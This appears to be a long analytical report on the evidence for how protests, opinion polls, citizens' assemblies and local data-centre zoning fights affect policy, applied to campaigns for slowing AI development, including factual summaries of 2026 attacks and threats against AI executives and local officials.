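Historical cases rarely show whether a campaign changed a decision, because the anger that makes people protest can also change how they vote. A simple comparison of towns with large and small protests can't separate the effect of the protests from the effect of the anger.

Researchers address this problem in two main ways. In a natural experiment, chance makes some protests larger than others for reasons unrelated to public opinion. In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read about different protests. Natural experiments can measure real votes, but they depend on assumptions about how chance operated. Controlled experiments need fewer assumptions but usually measure only what people say a few minutes after reading a description.

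### Rain on the Tea Party rallies

On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, a new conservative movement called the Tea Party held rallies in more than 500 places. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues compared rallies where it rained with rallies where it didn't.

The organisers had set the date in advance, and rain keeps some people at home. Madestam and colleagues compared counties that had at least 0.1 inch of rain that day with counties that had less. They adjusted for each county's usual chance of rain in April, population, region, demographics and earlier voting. Among otherwise similar counties, whether it rained that day was close to random.

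In the 2010 congressional elections, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in the dry counties, compared with an average of about 15%. Votes for Democrats hardly changed. The researchers estimated the effect of each protester by dividing the difference in votes by the difference in attendance. Their figures imply that dry weather brought out roughly an extra 0.08% of the population, so each additional protester produced about 12.6 additional Republican votes. An extra 0.1% of the population at the rallies raised the Republican share of votes cast by 1.9 points.

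Most of those votes must have come from people who had stayed home. Dry weather in 2009 roughly doubled local attendance at the following year's rallies and increased donations. Eighteen months after the first rallies, people in dry districts were about 6 points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly. Newspaper coverage showed no lasting difference, so Madestam and colleagues think personal contact within local groups mattered most. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts.

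The figure of 12.6 votes per protester depends on the assumption that rain affected the election only by reducing attendance. If wet rallies were also shorter and less inspiring for the people who did come, as they may have been, the figure overstates the effect of attendance. A single weather system also covers many neighbouring counties, so the 2,758 counties in the analysis are not all independent comparisons. As a check, the researchers substituted rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008. None of those dates produced as large a combined effect, so the evidence that there was an effect is stronger than the evidence for its size.

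### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

The political scientist Omar Wasow asked whether peaceful and violent protests led by Black Americans moved white voters in opposite directions. He counted a county as exposed if a protest with at least ten participants (or, in a second dataset, at least ten arrests) took place within 100 miles during the two years before a presidential election. He followed the same counties through the 1964, 1968 and 1972 elections, which removed the influence of permanent differences between them.

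In counties that were about 90% white, exposure to peaceful protest raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 points, while exposure to protests in which participants used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, had championed civil rights, while Richard Nixon, the 1968 Republican candidate, campaigned on being tough on crime.

Wasow examined 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Because violence might have broken out mainly where white voters were already leaving the Democrats, he used rainfall as a source of chance variation in where it occurred. He estimated that violent protest nearby lowered the Democrats' vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points that November. Rain in the days before the assassination, or later in April when the unrest had mostly ended, had no detectable relation to the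 vote.

When Wasow compared similar counties without using rainfall, he estimated the loss from the April violence at only 1.6 to 1.8 points. The rainfall estimates are at least three times as large, so the size of the effect is uncertain, although all the estimates point in the same direction. Wasow assumed an effect of about 2 points when he simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violence. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat, beat Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

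Wasow attributes the difference largely to press coverage. Newspapers tended to write about civil rights when protesters were peaceful, especially if the police attacked them, and about riots and disorder when protesters were violent. Public concern followed a similar pattern. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. By August 1967, about 41% named crime or disorder.

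Violence does not always move voters this way. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot mobilised some voters and increased support for certain local education measures. Enos told Stanford Social Innovation Review that Wasow's results might not apply today, because racial politics have changed and the 1960s riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

### Protest and share prices

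Company managers answer to investors rather than voters. Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied 342 protests against listed American companies, all reported in the *New York Times* between 1962 and 1990. They calculated how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then measured how far its returns departed from that pattern around each protest. They measured from 20 days before the protest, because investors may hear of one in advance, to five days after.

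On average, share prices fell about 1% below the level King and Soule expected. Each extra paragraph in the newspaper's report was associated with a further fall of about 0.1 percentage points. Protests about workers or consumers had larger effects. Neither the number of protesters nor an accompanying boycott made a significant difference.

Other company news could explain part of the fall in share price. When King and Soule left out 68 protests that coincided with events such as layoffs or acquisitions, the average fall shrank from 1% to 0.4%. They also included only protests reported in a national newspaper, and did not measure whether the companies changed their conduct. In the two-player model of a race, a penalty changes a competitor's decision only if it exceeds the gain from racing, so a company that expects to dominate AI would probably not slow down to avoid a fall of 1%.

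### Extreme tactics and the radical flank

The controlled experiments test how onlookers react to a protest's tactics. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which people learned about protests that were either moderate or extreme. They defined extreme tactics as those that were harmful to others or highly disruptive, such as vandalising property or blocking a highway. The movements included campaigns for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump.

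Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments, and in five they also reduced support for its central cause. Participants' politics made little difference. Participants who read about extreme actions tended to consider them immoral and to identify less with the people responsible.

A movement's radical flank consists of the groups whose tactics or demands are more extreme than the others'. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how a radical flank affects the movement's more moderate groups. In two experiments with 2,772 participants in total, people read about one group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone.

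In the climate experiment, participants read that the first group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The first group was much less popular when it was described as violent. But people who had just read about the violence supported the moderate group more, at 73.15 on a 100-point scale compared with 69.31. Their stated willingness to act on its behalf was also higher, at 53.13 compared with 48.88. Support for the moderates also increased slightly in the animal rights experiment.

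The first group's demands mattered less than its tactics. Asking for an end to all fossil fuel use within a year, instead of a 15-year phase-out in cars and buildings, made the group less popular but did not affect support for the moderates. The violence did not reduce support for climate policies in general.

The two papers' results are compatible because they measure opinions about different groups. A person can dislike the stone-throwers and find the lobbyists more reasonable by comparison. If onlookers see only one movement, their dislike of the stone-throwers may spread to everyone in it. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured the positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and under separate names. In real politics, opponents can try to convince the public that the groups are the same.

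Two later experiments on environmental protest support only part of the radical flank finding. In one, a radical group raised support for the moderates, but in the other it only lowered support for the radicals.

The evidence about support for the cause is also mixed. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes experiments in which extreme climate protests made people less supportive of the activists but more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it. People who already consider a problem serious may reject a tactic without rejecting the cause.

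James Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, also objects that experimenters show every participant a protest, whereas most people never hear about an ordinary march. A disruptive protest may put off a larger share of the people who see it but still do more to raise an issue's salience (how much it weighs with people when they vote or act), because many more people see it. That would help a little-known cause more than one already in the news every day.

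### Experiments on messages about AI

Experiments on AI have focused more on what people read about the technology than on how campaigners behave. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines describing AI as a threat to humanity's survival, while others read about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits.

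Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about it but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. This is evidence against the common complaint that groups like PauseAI distract the public from more immediate problems. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not political action, so their findings don't show that a warning about extinction would bring anyone to a march or change a vote.

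Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a different message, that AI able to transform the economy will arrive soon. They gave American adults forecasts with different arrival dates and found little effect on support for policies such as retraining workers. A campaign with this message may therefore convince people that change is near without increasing their support for a particular policy.

Neither experiment compared protesters' tactics. A direct test would present every participant with the same demand, such as a conditional pause, and vary whether campaigners marched for it, blocked an office door or damaged a data centre. Researchers would need to measure support for both the demand and the campaigners, then measure it again some weeks later. Without such a test, predictions about AI campaigns have to rely on research into other movements.

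### Violence and threats over AI

In early April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre in his district. A note reading "No Data Centers" was under the doormat, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point.

On 10 April, an attacker threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that officers found a manifesto calling for killing AI executives and investors, and that he pleaded not guilty. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and details about his mental health emerged in court, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail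 at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

People with much less power than Altman also received threats. Ellis and colleagues found in police records that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) reports that a Michigan township treasurer resigned at a public meeting after receiving death threats over a planned data centre. By September, police had arrested residents at public meetings about data centres (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*). That month, Wilkins's *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (2026) reported an attack in which protesters left graffiti urging people to burn data centres.

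The main campaign groups condemned the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI and Stop AI both said Moreno-Gama had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). He had joined PauseAI's public forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier, and PauseAI disclosed in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had posted 34 messages there. The group said none contained an explicit call to violence, but it had flagged one as "ambiguous" (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter, told Fortune (2026) that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate.

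Critics could use Moreno-Gama's forum membership to connect the attack to peaceful campaigners, and some online commentators called him a "PauseAI activist". The radical flank experiments suggest that this connection matters. A peaceful group is likely to lose support if the public sees it and the attacker as one movement, but it might look more reasonable by comparison if people see him as a lone attacker whom the group condemns. PauseAI therefore had a practical reason to explain his involvement quickly, as well as a moral one to condemn the attack.

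These experiments do not show that violence would help moderate AI groups. Moderates gained only about four points out of 100, and the radicals in the climate experiment threw stones at cars rather than trying to kill anyone. Wasow's results suggest a larger harm, since an attack also shifts press coverage from AI to public order. After the attack on his home, Altman said that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Such calls also put pressure on peaceful critics, because their central claim is that AI companies may get everyone killed.

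Violence may still influence officials directly, by frightening them. Over 500 towns have restricted construction, and councils have closed public comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. Gizchina attributes the restrictions to the threats, but strong local opposition could have caused both, which is the same kind of problem the rainfall studies try to solve. Peaceful residents had often been asking for the restrictions anyway. The closure of public comment is easier to link to the threats, and it takes away those residents' usual way to object.

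How companies and police respond could also make violence more likely. Experts in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) argue that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can leave people desperate. The FBI has promised to prosecute attackers aggressively. Researchers in AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* warn that mass surveillance of peaceful protesters could push more people towards violence.

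### How far the findings carry over to AI

The Tea Party had advantages that AI campaigners lack. It drew hundreds of thousands of people on its first big day, while the largest AI marches of 2026 drew about a thousand. If each extra protester won 12.6 votes, as in 2010, a thousand would win 12,600, which could decide a close local election but would have little effect on a national one. Tea Party supporters also had an obvious party to vote for. Voters who want to slow the AI race can find sympathetic candidates, but neither major American party has adopted a pause as policy.

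Civil rights marchers demanded rights that officials openly denied them, and photographs of police beating peaceful people made the injustice plain. A march against the risk of losing control of AI produces no comparable picture. Campaigns over data centres or facial recognition are closer to the civil rights case, because residents can point to a building site or a wrongful arrest. Wasow's finding that violence shifted the press's attention to public order seems more likely to apply to AI protests, since it depends less on the subject of the protest.

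Climate protest is probably the closest match for campaigns about future AI risks. Both ask people to make sacrifices now to avoid greater harm later, and they share some organisers, including the Extinction Rebellion co-founder who helped start Pull the Plug. But most people had formed a view on climate change long before the experiments. Views on AI may be less settled, so a single protest or attack could change them more, in either direction.

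All of these studies measure responses within one country, such as American election results or a company's share price. None tests whether protest makes a government more willing to accept limits that also bind a foreign rival, which a pause in the AI race would need.

Researchers could repeat the rainfall comparison for AI if campaigners held enough rallies on a date set in advance. The walkout of October 2026 came closest to this, but 50 rallies as small as the one in San Francisco would probably be too few to reveal an effect on votes.

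## Opinion surveys and citizens' assemblies

Protesters are a small and unusual part of the public, so legislators look to opinion polls to judge how many voters share the protesters' demands. Pollsters consistently find that most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. It is much less clear what people want done, what they would give up to get it, and whether the issue affects their votes.

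### Too fast for most Americans

For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February. It found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. The rest were mostly unsure. In a May poll, 71% answered "too quickly" (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*).

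In late September the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too quickly". The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

The September poll came just after the reports of AI agents hacking companies and the executives' calls for a slower pace, but its result was almost the same as Pew's in February. Quinnipiac University asked the same question before and after those events. In March, 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did, a difference within the margin of error. The September news brought PauseAI tens of thousands of sign-ups in Britain, but it doesn't seem to have changed American opinion overall.

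Over a longer period, opinion has become more negative. Quinnipiac's figure was only 44% in April 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, almost reversing its fall from 40% in 2023.

### How the alternatives change support for a pause

Support for stopping work on more powerful systems ranges from 21% to 67%, depending largely on what else the pollster offers.

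| Poll | Choice offered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause until regulation is stronger | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
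| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

The highest figure comes from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey of 1,509 adults. Its question described the pause as something "some experts have proposed" and mentioned no downsides or alternative policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two policies at a time. Many people evidently prefer rules to a ban, even though they would take a ban over having no rules.

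Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave respondents more options. 77% wanted companies either to slow down or to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", but fewer than a third chose stopping. Campaigners can fairly say that most Americans want a slower race, but they have less basis for saying that most want a pause.

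### China, jobs, extinction and electricity bills

In two 2025 polls, large majorities preferred a careful approach to AI, whether or not the question mentioned China. In December 2025, Fox News's pollsters asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages AI's risks and a rapid one that keeps the United States ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). An Axios Harris poll offered a similar choice without mentioning China, and 77% preferred getting AI right even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*.

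The two questions differ in other ways, so comparing them is not a clean test. A pollster could run a cleaner one by mentioning China to a random half of the sample. A preference for care also doesn't mean that people would accept losing the lead, since they may think a careful country can still win. A harder question would be whether the United States should stop even if China continues. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the September AP-NORC poll considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

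Poll results on extinction depend most on the answer options. Quinnipiac reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), based on a poll with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, reports that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure and a sceptic the second, but the results are closer than they look, because only 38% in Quinnipiac's poll were "very" concerned.

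More people worry about work. In the ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, and 79% of Gallup's respondents expected fewer American jobs within ten years. The wording of the question matters here too. In March 2026, 70% of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac surveyed expected fewer job opportunities in general, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that AI would make their own jobs obsolete.

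Most Americans oppose new data centres when pollsters attach no conditions to them. About two-thirds of respondents in the ABC poll opposed building new ones in the country, and more opposed building them in their own communities. Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 65% opposed a local AI data centre and 24% supported one.

Electricity costs were a reason for 72% of the opponents, or nearly half of all adults. But interviewers read out only three possible reasons, electricity costs, water use and noise, so the survey didn't measure how many people oppose data centres to slow AI down. The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that some do object to the AI itself. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted a local ban. When the data centre came with safety, security and transparency rules for its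 AI and help for displaced workers, but no terms on electricity or water, only 38% wanted the ban and 47% would allow the data centre.

### Personal data and surveillance

More people fear for their personal data than believe AI is moving too fast. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expect it to become more secure.

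Most people also support rules for AI, although pollsters often ask about privacy together with other aims. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly. Because the question combined safety with data security, some of those who agreed may have cared about only one of them.

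People are divided over surveillance when it has a stated purpose. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 45% supported and 44% opposed the military's use of AI in surveillance "for security purposes". Among adults born since 1997, 58% were opposed. Domestic surveillance was a central issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but Quinnipiac didn't specify whether the military would be watching foreigners or Americans. The poll therefore gives little guidance on how the public would view a ban on mass surveillance at home.

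Surveys in Britain and the European Union found similar worries. In a 2025 survey of 3,513 British residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing their data with private companies to train AI. A Eurobarometer survey published that year found that 84% of people in the European Union thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency.

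### Europe and Asia

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of American and Italian adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 34% in the median country and 16% in South Korea.

The contrast with China is greater still. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans and 36% of people in the Netherlands. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Some respondents may also be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. Even so, the gap is so wide that Chinese leaders probably face less public pressure to slow down than American leaders do.

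People can be enthusiastic about AI products and still support limits on AI. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and reported in 2025 that 70% thought AI needed regulation.

### Who paid for the polls

Advocacy groups produced several of the survey figures that campaigners quote most often. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, designed and published its own survey. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe.

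Organisations close to the technology industry also commission polls. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded one of them, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to lead China in technology. Technology companies help fund another, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose 2026 poll found that 79% of Americans want a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. News organisations and universities sponsored the Fox, AP-NORC, ABC, Quinnipiac and Bentley-Gallup polls.

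The sponsors' interests seem to affect the choice and interpretation of questions more than the general direction of the answers. Quinnipiac, which does not campaign on AI, found 86% support for making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. This is higher than the support the AI Policy Institute found for any regulation it tested against an alternative. Readers need to be more cautious about the sponsors' interpretations. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a list of polls from the consumer group Public Citizen, concludes that voters overwhelmingly oppose AI's development. That goes too far, because two-thirds of the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred standards to a ban.

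Sampling also matters. Pew and NORC recruit their panels at random, while the AI Policy Institute used online panels that people had chosen to join. In its survey, concern was lowest among voters under 35, at 41%, and highest among those over 64, at 73%. The ABC poll found roughly the opposite, with 65% of adults under 30 considering AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Gallup and Pew also found the youngest adults to be the most negative. The questions were not identical, but the mismatch is a reason to distrust the institute's figures for age groups.

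### Opposition among people who use AI

Americans are using AI more even as they become more critical of it. Pew found that 49% used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them daily. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT.

In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% considered it good for them personally. These views can be compatible, since a person can find a chatbot useful at work and still want its maker to follow rules. But a campaign that asks people to give up AI will find fewer volunteers than one that asks them to support regulation.

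People can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, so their agreement is a poor guide to how much an issue matters to them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found five weeks before the November elections that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. The question did not measure whether they would abandon their usual party for such a candidate. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) similarly reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but that figure does not measure how much this opinion affects their vote.

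Voters would also have struggled to express this preference by choosing a party. Quinnipiac asked which party would do a better job on each of seven issues. On AI, 29% saw no difference or gave no opinion, the highest share of any issue, compared with 10% on the economy. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. A politician could gain support by taking up the issue, but until one party does, opinion on AI is unlikely to decide many votes.

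An open question about the country's most important problem is a better test, because people have to think of AI without prompting. Omar Wasow used such answers to trace the rise of civil rights as a public concern in the 1960s. Unprompted action, such as signing a petition, can also be informative. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* records that a British petition with that demand closed in September 2025 with 85 of the 10,000 signatures it needed for a government response. But many petitions fail because hardly anyone hears of them, so this one is weak evidence of how many people want an assembly.

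### How a citizens' assembly works

Poll respondents usually answer in seconds, without learning about a policy's downsides. Citizens' assemblies try to find out what people would want after studying the question.

Organisers normally choose assembly members in two stages. They first send invitations to thousands of randomly selected addresses. They then select a group from those who accept, so that it matches the population in age, sex, region, education and other characteristics. Climate Assembly UK, which British parliamentary committees commissioned in 2019, invited 30,000 households, received about 1,750 acceptances and selected 110 people.

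People who volunteer for several weekends of discussion may care more about the subject than those who don't. Climate Assembly UK corrected for this by also matching its members to the population's level of concern about climate change. An AI assembly could do the same by asking volunteers about the pace of AI development. Matching makes selection less fair, because people from groups with few volunteers are much more likely to be picked than others. In 2021, Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published a selection algorithm in *Nature* that raises the lowest chance of selection among volunteers as far as the quotas allow.

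Members then hear from experts and people the decision would affect, question them, and discuss the evidence in small groups with trained facilitators. They draft recommendations and vote on them. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, which incorporates the OECD's principles of good practice, treats acting on the results as a separate stage. The organisers have considerable power over the outcome, since they set the question and choose the speakers. For example, an assembly asked how a council should use AI can't easily recommend that companies stop building it.

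### What assemblies on AI have recommended

Deliberation sometimes produces distinctions that a poll would miss. In 2019 a research centre in Manchester and Britain's data protection regulator ran two citizens' juries, smaller versions of an assembly, with 18 members each. The jurors chose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could explain their decisions. They mostly preferred accuracy for medical decisions but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator drew on the findings in its guidance for organisations.

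The Ada Lovelace Institute convened 50 people in 2020 to consider biometric identification. They asked for stronger laws, an independent body to oversee the technology's use and minimum standards for deploying it, but did not reject it outright. The institute recruited participants for diversity instead of drawing them by lot.

In Snohomish County, Washington, officials asked residents how the county should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes how 40 randomly selected people met over three weekends, considered issues from bias to the environmental effects of data centres, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The non-profits New America and Civic Genius helped present the results. *The Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Rempel, Leeming and colleagues, 2025) documents a regional assembly in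 Britain.

Organisers sometimes use the word "assembly" for other kinds of meeting. The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) presents 16 recommendations from a meeting of 99 people from different sectors, not a random sample of the public. The participants wanted access to public data, especially Scottish health records, to depend on a clear public benefit. They also called for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI that would include children. The university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* more precisely calls the June event a "stakeholder assembly".

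The campaign group Pull the Plug announced a public meeting after its London march on 5 December 2026 to discuss the results of what it called "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI". It described those results as a "democratic people's mandate". The group had earlier promised to set up an assembly itself if the government refused to fund one. The assembly's authority would depend on how the organisers had selected and briefed its members. Support from marchers at an open meeting would not add to that authority, because they are not a representative sample.

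### Whether anyone has to respond

Governments normally treat these bodies as advisory. Belgium convened 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI during its presidency of the EU Council in 2024, but gave them no power to bind it or the EU. The British government supported a public dialogue on AI skills, but *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) states that the dialogue's findings and recommendations do not represent government policy. Pull the Plug was still asking for binding assemblies in December 2026, which suggests that ministers had not agreed to be bound by the assembly it was celebrating.

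Leaders may break even a public promise to a citizens' assembly. Emmanuel Macron told the 150 members of France's climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". After they reported in 2020, he rejected three immediately, and his government later weakened or dropped others.

Taiwan is the most encouraging example of a government acting on an assembly's advice about AI. In March 2024 the government texted 200,000 random numbers and brought 447 people together online to discuss fraud and false information, including advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. Participants supported making platforms verify who was paying for advertisements, and in July the legislature passed a law requiring this. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has since promoted the method abroad, and Frazier (2026) interviewed her about it for *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*.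 Officials already wanted to tackle fraud, and few voters were likely to defend fake advertisements, so the assembly may have shaped and hastened the law without being the reason for it.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to consider how fast frontier development should go. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants similar assemblies to have a formal place in international talks. Such a body could ask what people would accept if a rival might not stop, a question that polls leave out. Its members would include Chinese and American citizens who had heard the same evidence. But a recommendation to slow down would bind nobody unless the US and Chinese governments had agreed beforehand to act on it, and an assembly independent of both could not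 make them do so.

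## Local campaigns against data centres

Developers of large American data centres usually need approval from local officials, and the White House can't grant it instead. This lets a town council block construction, whereas a citizens' assembly can usually only advise. By 2026 residents in almost every state were trying to use this local power, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the AI race.

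### What a developer has to ask for

Many developers choose farmland or sites near homes, where zoning rules don't allow data centres, so they have to ask the local authority to rezone the land or grant a special permit. Typically a planning commission holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and elected officials then vote. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* describes 16 disputed projects. In one of them, in Peculiar, Missouri, officials stopped a $1.5 billion proposal by removing data centres from the zoning code.

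Residents who lose a zoning vote can still contest the project at a later stage. After supervisors in Fairfax County, Virginia, gave a data centre initial approval in 2024, opponents turned to opposing the new substation and power lines it needed, which required a state commission's consent. Opponents of a data centre in Fort Worth, Texas, lost a council vote and planned to contest the project's compliance with city water rules.

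Residents can also contest the tax breaks offered to data centres. In King George County, Virginia, a newly elected board voted to renegotiate an agreement that included a tax reduction for a $6 billion Amazon project. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, gave themselves a say over future tax incentives, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy.

Residents can also go to court or vote out officials who support a data centre. In Warrenton, Virginia, a court ordered Amazon to wait at least a year, and every council member who had backed its data centre lost re-election. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in 2023, and the new board cancelled the project they had supported.

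Opponents can stop a project by blocking any one of these approvals. They have less leverage where the zoning already allows a data centre. In Henrico County, Virginia, the company DC Blox withdrew a $500 million plan, then proposed a smaller building on a part of the site that needed no rezoning. Developers have also started suing to overturn refusals, with some early success, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

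### From proposal to withdrawal in Howell Township

Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a typical dispute in Howell Township, which has about 8,000 people and is in southern Michigan. A developer wanted a zoning exemption for a billion-dollar data centre, reportedly for Meta. About three people normally attended the township's planning commission meetings, but hundreds came on 23 September 2025, and the commission had to move to a larger space. More than a hundred people spoke against the plan, and the meeting went on past 2 a.m.

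In November, residents won a six-month moratorium on data centres in their township, and the developer later withdrew. The moratorium meant months of waiting with no promise of approval, though it did not reject the project.

### How Data Center Watch counts

Journalists most often quote figures from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. It calls itself nonpartisan and compiles its data from local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. It gives away summaries and sells detailed reports, so it benefits if developers and investors consider local opposition a serious risk.

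Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if the authorities refused it or the developer withdrew it because of opposition. It counts a project as delayed if it has fallen behind schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer withdraws a project and proposes a similar one nearby, the new proposal counts separately and the first remains blocked. The blocked total can therefore include computing capacity that a company later builds a few miles away.

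Data Center Watch's first report covered May 2024 to March 2025 and counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. Two projects account for about 60% of the combined $64 billion: a $14 billion proposal in Arizona and the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia. The report also includes a cancellation from July 2023, before the stated period began. It classes the Henrico County project as blocked, although the developer had revived it on the same site, which should make it a delay under Data Center Watch's rule. However, the total also leaves out three delayed projects of undisclosed value, which makes it too low in that respect.

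Later figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*, *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026* reports, and from two articles about its work, *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 – March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 |
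| April – June 2025 | Not in the summary | $98 billion | Not in the summary |
| All of 2025 | "Dozens" | $152 billion or $156 billion | 396 |
| January – March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | 833 |
| April – June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The first three periods overlap, so their totals cannot be added. A single quarter accounted for most of the 2025 value, which suggests that a few huge projects can dominate the figures. The drop in the second quarter of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that opposition was fading.

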